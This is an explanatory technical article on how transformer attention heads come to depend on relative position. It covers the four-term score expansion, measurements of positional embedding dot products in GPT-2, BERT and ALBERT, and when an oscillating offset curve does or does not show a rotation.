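# How attention heads use relative position: positional dot products and query-key rotations

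## What does it mean for an attention head to use relative position?

An attention head is the component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models, that moves information between positions in a text. For each word or word fragment, it computes how much to draw from each of the others within its reach, then copies over a weighted mixture. Some heads select mainly by meaning and others mainly by position, including a common type that draws almost entirely on the previous word. To do this throughout a text, a head needs attention weights that depend on relative position, the distance between two positions, rather than on the positions themselves. The attention computation doesn't include distance by default, so a model has to get it from elsewhere, and researchers have examined the vectors and weights of trained models to find out how.

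### From tokens to attention weights

A language model first splits its text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and looks up a learned vector, the token embedding, for each. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the residual stream as a communication channel, since later layers can use what earlier ones added. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use because it is small and open, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

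An attention head multiplies the residual vector x_i at position i by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value. The attention score between positions i and j is the dot product of the query at i with the key at j. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues divide this score by the square root of the key's dimension because they suspected that large dot products would slow learning. A softmax then turns the scores for one query into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output at i is the weighted sum of the values, after one more learned projection.

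Models that generate text from left to right use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so those tokens get a weight of zero.

Query and key are both linear in the residual vectors, so two of the matrices collapse into one:

score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ M x_j, where M = W_Qᵀ W_K

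M is the query-key matrix. It need not be symmetric, so the score can change when the two tokens swap roles. In models such as GPT-2, LayerNorm is applied before the head. It centres each residual vector, rescales it to a standard size, and applies a learned gain and shift. Elhage and colleagues observe that all of this except the rescaling can be folded into the neighbouring weights. Formulas for the score usually omit LayerNorm.

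### Attention without positions

The score x_iᵀ M x_j depends on the positions i and j only through the vectors x_i and x_j. If these vectors contain only token embeddings, the score between "thanked" and "Anna" is the same wherever the two words appear. Suppose a one-layer model without positional information is given "Anna thanked Ben because" and then "Ben thanked Anna because". At "because", the head attends to the same four vectors in both cases, so their weights and weighted sum are the same, and the model predicts the same next word. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes the input to attention as a set, and the causal mask as a filter that returns the members visible to a given query.

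Without a mask, the result is general. If the tokens are reordered, each output moves with its token, which is called permutation equivariance. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) distinguishes this from permutation invariance, where the output at each position would stay the same after any reordering. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves by induction over the layers that a whole transformer is also permutation equivariant, and concludes that such a network cannot solve any task that depends on token order.

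The induction requires every token to have access to every other, which a causal mask prevents. In the example, "thanked" can attend to "Anna" in one sentence and to "Ben" in the other. Its output therefore differs, and a second-layer head at "because" can read that difference. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) connects this asymmetry with the work of Haviv and colleagues, who in 2022 successfully trained causal transformers with no positional encoding. "Unordered set" therefore exactly describes what one causal layer has to work with at a given query, but deeper models can recover some order information because of the mask.

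### Two ways of supplying position

Most models encode position explicitly instead of relying on the mask to convey order. Vaswani and colleagues gave each position a vector and added it to the embedding of the token there. These vectors consisted of sines and cosines at many frequencies, with wavelengths from 2π to 10,000 · 2π positions. For any fixed shift k, the vector for position i + k is a linear function of the vector for position i, and they chose this form because they hypothesized that this property would make attention at a fixed distance easy to learn. They also tried learned vectors, with nearly identical results. GPT-2 uses a learned table of 1,024 positional embeddings p_i, one for each position, trained like its other weights. Li (2026) points out in *Position Encoding in Transformers* that nothing in the design of such a table constrains how neighbouring vectors differ, so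 any regularity in it comes from training.

The other way is to rotate the query and the key, each by angles proportional to its own position, as rotary position embeddings (RoPE) do. The rotations affect the score only through the difference between the two positions, and they add nothing to the residual stream. Some models, such as Google's language model T5, instead add a learned number for each distance directly to the score.

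### Offset, relative and absolute

Let i be the position of the query and j the position of the key. The offset is

Δ = i − j

The token itself is at Δ = 0, the previous token at Δ = 1, and the one before that at Δ = 2. Under a causal mask, Δ is never negative. The opposite sign is also common. *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* (Ke, He and Liu, 2020) uses j − i, which puts the previous token at −1.

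A head uses absolute position if its scores depend on i or j themselves, as when it always favours the first token of the text. A head uses relative position to the extent that its scores depend on Δ, so that positions 12 and 11 get the same positional contribution as positions 900 and 899. Wennberg and Henter (2021), in *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, call this translation invariance, because shifting both positions by the same amount leaves the contribution unchanged. RoPE's rotation builds in this dependence on Δ. GPT-2's table gives the model only absolute positions, so the model has to learn any relative dependence.

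### The four terms of the score

In a model with added positional embeddings, a first-layer head receives t_i + p_i at position i, where t_i is the token embedding. Multiplying out the score gives four terms:

(t_i + p_i)ᵀ M (t_j + p_j) = t_iᵀ M t_j + t_iᵀ M p_j + p_iᵀ M t_j + p_iᵀ M p_j

Ke and colleagues wrote out this expansion for BERT, a Google language model that reads text in both directions. The usual names for the terms put the query's part first: content-content, content-position, position-content and position-position. *DeBERTa* (2020) uses these names for its own variant of attention.

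The content-content term depends only on the two tokens, so it can increase a pronoun's attention to names at any distance. The content-position term pairs the query's token with the key's position, so a particular token can attend more to a particular place. For example, a full stop might attend more to the opening of the text. The position-content term pairs the query's position with the key's token, so queries late in the text might attend more to line breaks, whatever their own tokens are.

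*Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (2025) interprets these two cross terms as linking words to grammatical slots such as subject and object, which makes "river flooded bank" more plausible than "bank flooded river". This is persuasive for three-word sentences that all begin at position 1, but in running text a subject may be at position 3 or position 703. Ke and colleagues doubted the link between words and absolute positions for much the same reason, because the way BERT's training passages are assembled lets a word appear almost anywhere. When they plotted the four terms for a batch of sentences in a trained BERT, both cross terms looked nearly uniform. A plot from one model is modest evidence, but it is what one would expect if words have little to do with their absolute positions.

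The position-position term, p_iᵀ M p_j, depends on the two positions but not on the tokens, and it can have the same value for all pairs at the same offset. *Momentum Attention* (2026) works out the simplest case, sinusoidal vectors with no M between them. The term is then a sum of cosines, cos(ω_m (i − j)), one for each frequency ω_m, so it depends only on the offset. The paper adds that only this term carries relative position.

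That is very nearly right for vectors tied to absolute positions, and the exception is instructive. Hold the tokens fixed. The content-position term is then some function a(j), and the position-content term some function b(i). Suppose that their sum depends only on i − j. Raising i by one changes the sum by b(i + 1) − b(i), an amount that does not involve j. But the change must also depend on i − j alone, and both conditions can hold only if it is constant. The two cross terms together can therefore produce a straight line in Δ and no other function of the offset. A sloping line has its maximum at an end of the permitted range, either at the token itself or at the start of the text, so it cannot by itself single out Δ = 1. A preference that peaks at the previous token and holds for every pair of tokens and positions has to come from the position-position term. (*DeBERTa* escapes this restriction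 because its positional vectors stand for distances in the first place, and its cross terms can vary with offset.)

The expansion is exact only in the first layer, and only if we ignore LayerNorm. In later layers, the residual stream also contains the output of earlier heads, which may mix content and position. LayerNorm divides t_i + p_i by a factor that depends on the whole sum, so the size of the positional terms varies somewhat with the token.

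p_iᵀ M p_j also differs from the plain dot product p_i · p_j, which leaves out M. The plain dot product depends only on the embeddings, which all first-layer heads share. Each head has its own M, which can amplify some directions, ignore others or turn one into another. Li similarly notes that the original transformer's sinusoidal vectors have dot products that depend only on offset, but that the model does not use those dot products as its scores and still has to learn to exploit them.

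### Previous-token heads

A previous-token head attends mainly to the token at Δ = 1. Heads fit this description to varying degrees. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models tended to have a few heads that strongly preferred certain relative positions, and they show one that attends to either the present token or the previous one. In a two-layer model, they describe a first-layer head that attends mostly to the previous token and, to a lesser extent, to the present token and the token two back.

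Previous-token heads matter because induction heads use their output to continue repeated text. After A B … A, an induction head raises the probability of B. The previous-token head copies information about each token into the residual stream of the next, so the residual stream at B contains information about A. The induction head, in a later layer, can then use that information to find B when A appears again.

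Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argue that this mechanism may account for most in-context learning, by which they mean a model's improvement at prediction as its context grows. Their evidence is causal for small attention-only models and mainly correlational for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an intervention on synthetic token sequences. Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance accuracy, while removing an equal number of other heads had little effect. A model of 3 billion parameters lost much of its accuracy but stayed above chance, so something besides the induction heads was contributing. Induction does not strictly require a previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues mention a second algorithm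 that does arithmetic on the positions themselves, which is available to models that keep positional embeddings in the residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues briefly explain in a note how M could select Δ = 1 in a model with added vectors. They assume that the positional embeddings are sinusoidal, or become so in training. A step along the text then rotates the embedding, and M can select an offset by applying a suitable rotation. Whether trained models fit this account depends on how the dot products between positional embeddings vary with offset, what the shape of that curve implies about a rotation, and whether the one-token shift applies to the query or the key.

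## How is the dot product between positional embeddings measured at each offset?

In a model that adds learned position vectors, the weights alone are enough to measure how the dot product p_i · p_j varies with offset. GPT-2 small has 1,024 position embeddings, each 768-dimensional, which form about half a million distinct pairs. The measurement reduces the dot products of these pairs to one number per offset, and a few choices in how this is done can change the result.

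### From the table to the offset curve

Let E be the matrix whose rows are the positional embeddings. Multiplying it by its own transpose gives the Gram matrix, the table of all the dot products:

G = E Eᵀ, so that G_ij = p_i · p_j

G is symmetric, because a dot product does not depend on the order of its two vectors, and the half with i ≥ j therefore contains everything. Pairs at the same offset lie on the same diagonal. The main diagonal (Δ = 0) holds the squared lengths of the embeddings, the next one (Δ = 1) holds the products of neighbours, and so on. The offset curve is the mean of each diagonal:

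g(Δ) = (1 / (n − Δ)) Σ p_i · p_(i−Δ), with i running from Δ to n − 1

where n is the number of positions.

In GPT-2 and similar models, position 0 and the last position are best left out because their embeddings are unlike the others. Each belongs to only one pair at any offset above zero, so at Δ = 1 they affect two of the 1,023 pairs and hardly matter. At Δ = 1,000, however, they affect two of only 24 pairs, and at Δ = 1,023 they form the only pair. Leaving both out removes this distortion, but it also leaves no pairs to measure at the two longest offsets.

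The next choice is whether to subtract the mean embedding, m, from every row. If all the embeddings have the same component in the direction of m, subtracting the mean lowers the whole curve by |m|² without changing its shape. If that component varies with position, the shape changes too. The centred rows sum to zero, so the entries of their Gram matrix also sum to zero. The diagonal entries are positive, so some of the others must be negative. Negative values in a centred curve therefore don't by themselves show that any of the original embeddings point in opposing directions.

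The same choice arises in principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. PCA normally starts by subtracting the mean. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) skipped this step in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* when they plotted the internal vectors of GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA, to preserve the position of the origin.

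Dividing each dot product by the lengths of its two vectors gives the cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1 and equals 1 at Δ = 0. Ning and colleagues warn that a few vectors of outlying length can obscure the structure among the others, and they note that rescaling to unit length emphasizes direction. In an offset curve, length matters most at long offsets. Suppose the first 100 embeddings have unusual lengths. They appear in about a tenth of the pairs at Δ = 1 but about four-fifths at Δ = 900, because one of two positions that far apart must be near the start of the context. The far end of the raw curve then reflects changes in both direction and length.

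Halvdansson (2025) points out in *What do learned positional embeddings look like?* that the squared distance between two unit vectors u and v is 2(1 − u · v), where u · v is their cosine similarity. A cosine curve that falls slowly at first therefore means that the embeddings of neighbouring positions point in nearly the same direction.

Neither the raw nor the normalised dot product is exactly what a head receives, because LayerNorm divides the sum t_i + p_i by a single factor. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, found that token and positional embeddings in GPT-2 are almost orthogonal, with a cosine of at most 0.15, so the length of the sum is roughly √(|t_i|² + |p_i|²). Past the first 100 positions, |p_i| varies only moderately, and the factor then depends on the token but hardly on the position. The raw and normalised curves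 should therefore have much the same shape over most of GPT-2's context. When an analysis uses both corrections, centring should come before normalising, because subtracting a mean from unit vectors makes their lengths unequal again.

The mean of each diagonal needs a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation of the dot products at that offset. Suppose that embeddings 50 positions apart have a dot product of 2 in the first half of the context and −2 in the second half. Their mean would be about zero, even though the embeddings are related throughout the context. Averaging would also partly cancel a wave whose period drifts over the context. The offset nearly determines the dot product only where the spread is small. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of pairs would not give a valid standard error, because pairs on a diagonal share positions and adjacent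 pairs are nearly copies.

### One score for the whole matrix

In their 2021 paper, Wennberg and Henter condensed the spread of all the diagonals into one number. A Toeplitz matrix is one in which every diagonal is constant, as G would be if its entries depended only on offset. Their score is the share of the variance in G that the best-fitting Toeplitz matrix T explains:

R² = 1 − Σ (G_ij − T_ij)² / Σ (G_ij − Ḡ)²

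Both sums run over all pairs of positions, and Ḡ is the mean of all the entries. T can have any single value along each diagonal, and the squared error is smallest when that value is the mean of G's entries on the diagonal. The best-fitting T is therefore the offset curve written out as a matrix, and the numerator is the sum of squared deviations from it.

For example, suppose the Gram matrix for three positions has rows (5, 3, 0), (3, 4, 1) and (0, 1, 3). Averaging the dot products at offsets 0, 1 and 2 gives an offset curve of 4, 2, 0. The squared deviations from this curve sum to 6, and those from the overall mean sum to about 25.6, so R² is about 0.77. Offset therefore accounts for roughly three-quarters of the variation, and the rest depends on where the pair is in the sequence.

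Sinusoidal embeddings score exactly 1 because their dot products depend only on offset. The score doesn't measure the shape of the curve, so a curve that falls steadily can score as high as one that oscillates.

Embeddings with no positional structure still score above zero. Random vectors of similar length in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so their Gram matrix has large values on the main diagonal and small noise elsewhere, and a Toeplitz matrix can reproduce that diagonal. For n independent random vectors in d dimensions, a rough calculation gives an R² of d / (d + n). That is 0.2 for 512 positions in 128 dimensions, the size of the table in ALBERT (a compact variant of BERT), but 0.6 for 512 positions in 768 dimensions, the size in BERT base. It is therefore safest to compare scores between models with tables of the same size. When the sizes differ, leaving out the main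 diagonal would help.

### BERT and its relatives

Wennberg and Henter plotted the Gram matrices of BERT and of RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA, three later models built on its design. Diagonal stripes became steadily clearer across four of the models ordered from oldest to newest, which was also the order of increasing performance. RoBERTa and ELECTRA had much stronger stripes than BERT.

In most versions of BERT, the stripes were far more pronounced among the first 128 positions than elsewhere. BERT's developers trained it mostly on sequences of 128 tokens and moved to 512 only for the last tenth of training. In the versions that distinguish capital letters, the last 128 positions formed a uniform block, and Wennberg and Henter suspect that these embeddings are almost untrained. A single offset curve for such a table would average embeddings that had plenty of training with others that had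 almost none.

In ALBERT models of several sizes, R² rose from version 1 to version 2, which was trained for longer, and the average score on a set of language benchmarks also rose. All the ALBERT tables have 128 dimensions, so a difference in dimension can't explain the rise in R². This supports the claim that the dependence on offset develops during training. It is weaker evidence that the dependence improves performance, since longer training could raise both R² and the benchmark scores.

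Wang and Chen (2020) compared models' position embeddings by cosine similarity in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*. BERT's embeddings were similar at nearby positions but had no discernible pattern at longer range, and its plot had a visible break at position 128. RoBERTa's plot looked like BERT's, with some limited patterns close to the diagonal. Wang and Chen also trained a simplified RoBERTa with a smaller batch size and shorter text blocks. Its plot resembled BERT's without the break, which is consistent with BERT's two-stage training having caused the break. GPT-2's embeddings and the sinusoidal ones had obvious periodic patterns.

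The regression results were consistent with the plots. A linear model could recover the position from GPT-2's first 512 positional embeddings with an average error of about 1 position, compared with 6 for RoBERTa and 34 for BERT.

Wang and Chen attributed the difference mainly to the training task. BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, for which nearby words may be enough, while GPT-2 predicts each token from the preceding ones alone. The task can't be the whole explanation, because ALBERT also learns to fill in missing words and its embeddings are periodic. In *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure*, Wennberg and Henter (2024) applied PCA to the position embeddings of twelve BERT and ALBERT models. In ALBERT base v2, ten principal components held nearly all the variance. The components came in pairs resembling a sine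 and a cosine of the same frequency, and the strongest frequencies included 1, 5, 15 and 49 cycles over the 512 positions. A Gram matrix rebuilt from only a few of the leading components already showed the diagonal stripes. BERT's variance was less concentrated, with ten components holding 62% of it in the uncased base model.

The same paper contrasts these stripes with the weak off-diagonal products of sinusoidal embeddings, and suggests that sinusoidal embeddings lack translation-equivariant structure. But the sinusoidal Gram matrix is exactly Toeplitz. Its stripes may be faint on a heat map, which is a good reason to calculate R² rather than judge by eye.

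In a scatter plot of their two leading components, ALBERT base v2's positional embeddings trace almost a full circle, except for the first and the last, which lie away from it. Wennberg and Henter give a plausible explanation. During training, the first position always holds one special token and the last position another, and the model only ever uses the sum of the token embedding and the positional embedding. Adding any vector to the first positional embedding and subtracting it from the special token's embedding would leave that sum unchanged. The positional embedding on its own is therefore largely arbitrary, and it makes little sense to include its dot products in an average.

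### GPT-2's helix

*GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* (Adam Yedidia, 2023) is the best-known description of GPT-2's table. Yedidia left out position 0, a constant outlier, and applied PCA to the rest. In GPT-2 small, the first three principal components held about 90% of the variance, and along them the embeddings traced a helix from the beginning of the context to the end. The last position, 1,023, lay off the curve, and Yedidia did not know why.

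Yedidia compared nine models of the GPT-2 family, four from OpenAI and five that researchers at Stanford trained. Eight had a clear helix, but the shape was only faintly visible in OpenAI's largest model, GPT-2 XL. The Stanford helices had more loops and were less regular, and three dimensions captured less of their variance. The architecture does not determine the number of loops, since it differed between the two groups. The groups had different training data, but Yedidia did not know whether this caused the differences.

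OpenAI's helices were also frayed at the start. Removing the first 100 positions eliminated the fraying and let the three components explain substantially more of the variance, but it made very little difference to the Stanford models. An offset curve for an OpenAI model is therefore worth calculating both with and without the early positions.

Yedidia credits Lukas Finnveden with an earlier observation that the cosine similarity between rows of the table is periodic, and cites a Reddit post whose author had noticed that many single entries of the embeddings look like sine waves when plotted against position. Wang and Chen had also published a heat map of GPT-2 in 2020 that showed the periodicity. Yedidia explained these observations with a single shape, a helix. As one moves along a helix, each coordinate rises and falls, and so does the similarity to a fixed starting point.

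*Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* sorts the 768 coordinates by the size of their positional values and plots the 60 largest. Some change almost linearly with position. Others are periodic, with a shared period of half the context and many different phases. A helix with two turns over the 1,024 positions would produce this combination of linear and periodic coordinates. However, the waves are closer to straight segments than to true sines, and the coordinates sometimes behave quite differently in the first ten or so positions.

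A helix also shows why the spread along each diagonal matters. For points on a circle around the origin, the dot product depends only on the angle between them, so equal steps along the circle give a Toeplitz matrix. A helix also moves along an axis, which adds a term z_i z_j to each dot product, where z_i is the distance of position i along the axis from the middle of the context. This term is close to zero for neighbours in the middle and large for neighbours near either end. Even a perfectly regular helix therefore gives a dot product matrix whose diagonals are not constant, and its R² is below 1.

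### A two-layer model

The same features appear in a much smaller model. In *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*, Farrell examined a model from TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying language models. The model has the same context length as GPT-2 but only two layers, both of them attention layers.

Farrell plotted raw dot products. For a typical position, the dot product with its neighbours is positive, falls as the distance grows, and then begins to oscillate. To compare positions, Farrell also took the dot products of positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 with all other positions and lined them up by relative distance. These are only four rows of the Gram matrix, all from the beginning of the context. Averaging over whole diagonals would summarize the matrix better.

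Position 0 was anomalous here as well. Its dot products with nearby positions were negative and smaller in magnitude than those of other neighbouring pairs. Farrell suggests two possible reasons, but the measurements don't distinguish between them. Training may have put a special token at the start of every text, in which case the argument about ALBERT's first position would apply. Or the anomaly may arise because a token at position 0 has no earlier token to attend to.

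The embeddings were longest near the start, got shorter over the early positions and then stayed roughly constant in length. Farrell could not explain the asymmetry and wondered whether it came from the training procedure. Because the lengths vary, the normalised curve is a useful check on the raw one.

The first two principal components again traced what looked like a helix, except that position 1,023 fell close to (0, 0). The plot shows only two directions, and in ordinary PCA its origin is the mean embedding, not the zero vector, so this embedding could still be long in some other direction. Farrell uses the apparently near-zero embedding as tentative evidence about whether the model rotates queries or keys. Measuring the length of p_1023 in the full space would show whether it is nearly zero.

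### Models that do not oscillate, and models without a table

Most of these results come from heat maps and PCA plots. In *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, Luo and Love (2025) instead calculated offset curves by averaging the cosine similarities at each distance, and they covered a wider range of models. GPT-2's curves oscillated smoothly at every model size. This is compatible with Yedidia's result for GPT-2 XL, since an oscillation can be spread over more than three dimensions.

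Other models with learned tables were less regular. In Meta's OPT family, the model with 350 million parameters had oscillations like GPT-2's, but the 125-million model and all the larger ones that Luo and Love tested did not. In Galactica, which Meta trained on scientific text, the smaller models' curves oscillated, while the 6.7-billion model's curve was closer to a steady decline. Two models with GPT-2's architecture that were trained on Python code had different patterns again. Luo and Love conclude that training data shapes the curve, which is plausible, although such models tend to differ in more than their data.

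They also examined models with the smallest GPT-2 architecture, trained on neuroscience articles with the text in forward, backward or permuted order. In all three, similarity declined weakly up to a distance of about 450 tokens, became negative and then returned to zero. Similarity can apparently fall with distance even when the training text is not in its natural order. Strong oscillation is common in GPT-2 and some of its contemporaries but is not a general property of learned positional embeddings.

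These findings apply to an older generation of language models. As Luo and Love note, the LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families use RoPE, as do most current models with public weights, and such models have no table of positional embeddings from which to calculate a Gram matrix. The difference is easy to overlook. In the comments on Yedidia's post, one reader presented PCA graphs for Mistral 7B and Pythia 14M in which the variance was spread over all the dimensions. Another reader pointed out that both models use rotary embeddings and have no positional embedding matrix, and the first concluded that the graphs probably showed the rotary embeddings instead. Wennberg and Henter left RoPE out of their 2024 analysis because it has no such matrix, though they add that models in other fields, such as computer vision, still use learned tables.

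## Does a curve that falls and then oscillates show a rotation?

In *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*, the measured positional dot products fall with distance and then oscillate. Farrell's intuition from this curve is that some rotation carries each position to the next, and that the query and key matrices could use it to move along the text. A fixed rotation does produce curves like this, but so do several things that are not rotations, and the averaged curve alone can't distinguish between them.

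### From equal dot products to a rotation

Suppose that a Gram matrix is exactly Toeplitz, so that p_i · p_j = g(i − j) for every pair. Moving both positions on by one then leaves the dot product unchanged:

p_(i+1) · p_(j+1) = p_i · p_j

By this equation, the vectors p_0, …, p_(n−2) have the same lengths and the same angles between them as the vectors p_1, …, p_(n−1). There is therefore a single orthogonal matrix U (a matrix that preserves all lengths and angles), called the shift rotation, with U p_i = p_(i+1) for every i from 0 to n−2.

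To prove this, let U send any combination Σ c_i p_i of the first list to the same combination of the second, Σ c_i p_(i+1). This could go wrong only if two combinations gave the same vector but had different images. Their difference would be a combination equal to zero, and the squared length of its image is

|Σ c_i p_(i+1)|² = Σ c_i c_j p_(i+1) · p_(j+1) = Σ c_i c_j p_i · p_j = |Σ c_i p_i|² = 0

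The image is zero too, so U is well defined, and the same calculation shows that it preserves lengths. If the embeddings don't fill the whole space, equally many dimensions are left over on each side, and any length-preserving map between them completes U. The converse is immediate. If an orthogonal matrix carries each embedding to the next, it leaves all the dot products unchanged, so the Gram matrix is Toeplitz. ("Rotation" is slightly loose here, since an orthogonal matrix may also include a reflection.)

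Sinusoidal embeddings meet the condition exactly. For learned tables, *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) assumes a Toeplitz form, on the ground that the positional contribution to attention depends only on relative displacement. How well this holds in a trained model should be measured, for example with Wennberg and Henter's R².

Even an exact U can be uninformative. For example, suppose 512 embeddings in 768 dimensions have equal length and are all perpendicular to one another. Their Gram matrix has the same value all along the main diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it is Toeplitz and U exists. But U sends each embedding to the next, and knowing where it sends the first 500 doesn't help predict where it sends the 501st. The claim that a model has learned a rotation is interesting only if U is simpler than the table of embeddings it generates.

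### Why the curve falls and then oscillates

Every orthogonal matrix divides the space into perpendicular planes and turns the vectors in each plane by a fixed angle, ω_m. It may also leave some directions unchanged (eigenvalue 1) or flip them (eigenvalue −1). Applying U repeatedly to the first embedding generates the rest: p_i = U^i p_0. Let r_m be the length of p_0's component in plane m, and c the length of its component in the unchanged directions. In plane m, two embeddings Δ positions apart differ by an angle of ω_m Δ, so

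g(Δ) = c² + Σ r_m² cos(ω_m Δ)

A flipped direction fits the formula as a cosine with ω = π. The weights are squared lengths, so they can't be negative. The constant c² is a baseline around which the rest of the curve varies, and Farrell mentions a baseline like this when explaining the oscillation.

At Δ = 0, every cosine equals 1, so the curve starts at its maximum. For small offsets, each cosine is approximately 1 − ω_m²Δ²/2, so they all fall, and those with the largest ω_m fall fastest. At larger offsets, the cosines are out of phase and partly cancel. The curve rises again wherever enough of them return towards 1 together.

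The sinusoidal formula of Vaswani and colleagues, applied to an embedding of only eight dimensions, gives four planes with frequencies of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token, all with r_m = 1 and no baseline. The contributions of the four planes are easy to follow (each entry is rounded separately):

| Δ | cos Δ | cos 0.1Δ | cos 0.01Δ | cos 0.001Δ | g(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
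| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.54 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.78 |
| 28 | −0.96 | −0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 63 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 3.79 |

By Δ = 3, the fastest plane has made almost half a turn while the others have hardly moved, and the curve has lost half its height. At Δ = 6, the fastest plane has nearly completed a full turn, and the curve is almost back where it started. At Δ = 28, the first and second planes are both near a half turn, and the sum is close to zero. At Δ = 63, the first plane has made about ten turns and the second about one. Embeddings 63 positions apart are therefore slightly more alike than embeddings 6 positions apart, even though a regular rotation produced all of them.

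With a few frequencies the oscillation lasts, but with many the curve falls and then stays nearly flat. If K planes have equal weights and unrelated frequencies, the typical size of the curve at long offsets is 1/√(2K) of its starting value. That is 0.5 for two planes and 0.1 for 50. GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions have room for 384 planes, which would give a value below 0.04. Farrell supposed that the dot products need to oscillate at some point, but with hundreds of frequencies the oscillation could be too small to notice. The larger OPT models may therefore still have a shift rotation, even though their curves do not oscillate.

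### The same curve without a rotation

Imagine embeddings that move around a circle of radius 1, by 0.1 radians per token in the first half of the context and 0.2 in the second. No single U carries each embedding to the next, because the step changes halfway. At offsets much shorter than the context, nearly all pairs lie within one half or the other, so the averaged curve is close to

½ cos(0.1Δ) + ½ cos(0.2Δ)

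A table that does rotate, in two planes with these two frequencies and equal weights, has exactly this curve. The two tables differ only in the spread along each diagonal. At Δ = 31, the dot products in the first table are close to −1 in one half of the context and close to 1 in the other, while those in the second table are all close to zero.

The same problem arises with any table, even one of random vectors, because (1 − Δ/n) g(Δ) is always a sum of cosines with non-negative weights. This product equals the sum of p_i · p_(i−Δ) over all available pairs, divided by n. That sum is the autocorrelation of the embeddings, and the Fourier transform of an autocorrelation is a squared magnitude, which can't be negative. Since 1 − Δ/n is close to 1 at short offsets, g(Δ) itself is very nearly such a sum of cosines there. Finding positive weights when fitting cosines to an averaged curve is therefore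 no evidence of a rotation, because the averaging nearly guarantees them.

In GPT-2's helix, the coordinate z along its axis also adds a term z_i z_j to each dot product. If the helix advances a distance a per step, the average of this term at each offset is approximately a²(n² − 2nΔ − 2Δ²)/12. This average starts positive, falls steadily as Δ grows, and crosses zero at about Δ = 0.37n, or 375 in a context of 1,024. A straight line with no rotation therefore also has a falling offset curve, and part of the fall in a helix's curve comes from movement along its axis.

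For a helix of radius r that turns by an angle ω per step, the squared distances are better behaved than the dot products:

|p_i − p_j|² = 2r²(1 − cos ωΔ) + a²Δ²

The squared distances between points on the helix depend only on the offset between their positions. The same rigid motion, p_(i+1) = U p_i + b, carries each point to the next by turning it and sliding it along the axis. The slide b makes the dot products in the Gram matrix depend on absolute position as well as offset. For a table like GPT-2's, it would be fairer to ask whether the matrix of squared distances is Toeplitz.

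Subtracting the mean embedding forces some dot products to be negative. A similarity that was positive everywhere and only faded with distance will then dip below zero, which can easily be mistaken for the first half of a wave.

### Ringing and phantom oscillations

Some oscillations come from looking at only a few dimensions. Place 1,024 positions around a circle, so that there are no ends to worry about, and let each embedding resemble only its closest neighbours. The offset curve drops to zero within a few positions and stays there. The principal directions of this table are one constant direction and a long series of sine-cosine pairs, among which the slowest have slightly more variance than the rest. If an analyst keeps only the constant and the two slowest pairs, the curve becomes proportional to

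1 + 2 cos(2πΔ/n) + 2 cos(4πΔ/n)

This curve falls from 5 to zero at an offset of about 205, reaches −1.25 near 297 and rises back to 1 at 512. Engineers call this oscillation ringing. The full table also has a shift rotation, but with hundreds of frequencies, and discarding most of them produced the ringing. Rebuilding a Gram matrix from its leading components is therefore safer for ALBERT base v2 than for BERT, whose variance is less concentrated in those components. A model might also compress a local similarity into a few dimensions during training. The ringing would then be a real feature of its table, though possibly only a by-product of the compression.

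Smoothness has a similar effect. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) applied a two-dimensional cosine transform to the Gram matrix of positional vectors from trained transformers and found most of the energy in the lowest frequencies. The paper then derives the low-dimensional spiral shape from the smoothness of the Gram matrix. This explanation doesn't require the matrix to be Toeplitz. Biologists see the same shapes in single-cell gene activity data. In *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data*, simulated data in which only nearby items resemble each other have sinusoidal first and second principal components, which form a horseshoe when plotted against each other.

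Neuroscientists have faced the same problem. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, Shinn showed that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that are only smooth, or that are shifted copies of one brief signal. Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss this result in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* and add that jPCA, a related technique used to look for rotations in neural recordings, can find them where none exist. Likewise, fitting a rotation closely to a smooth table may not confirm that the table contains one.

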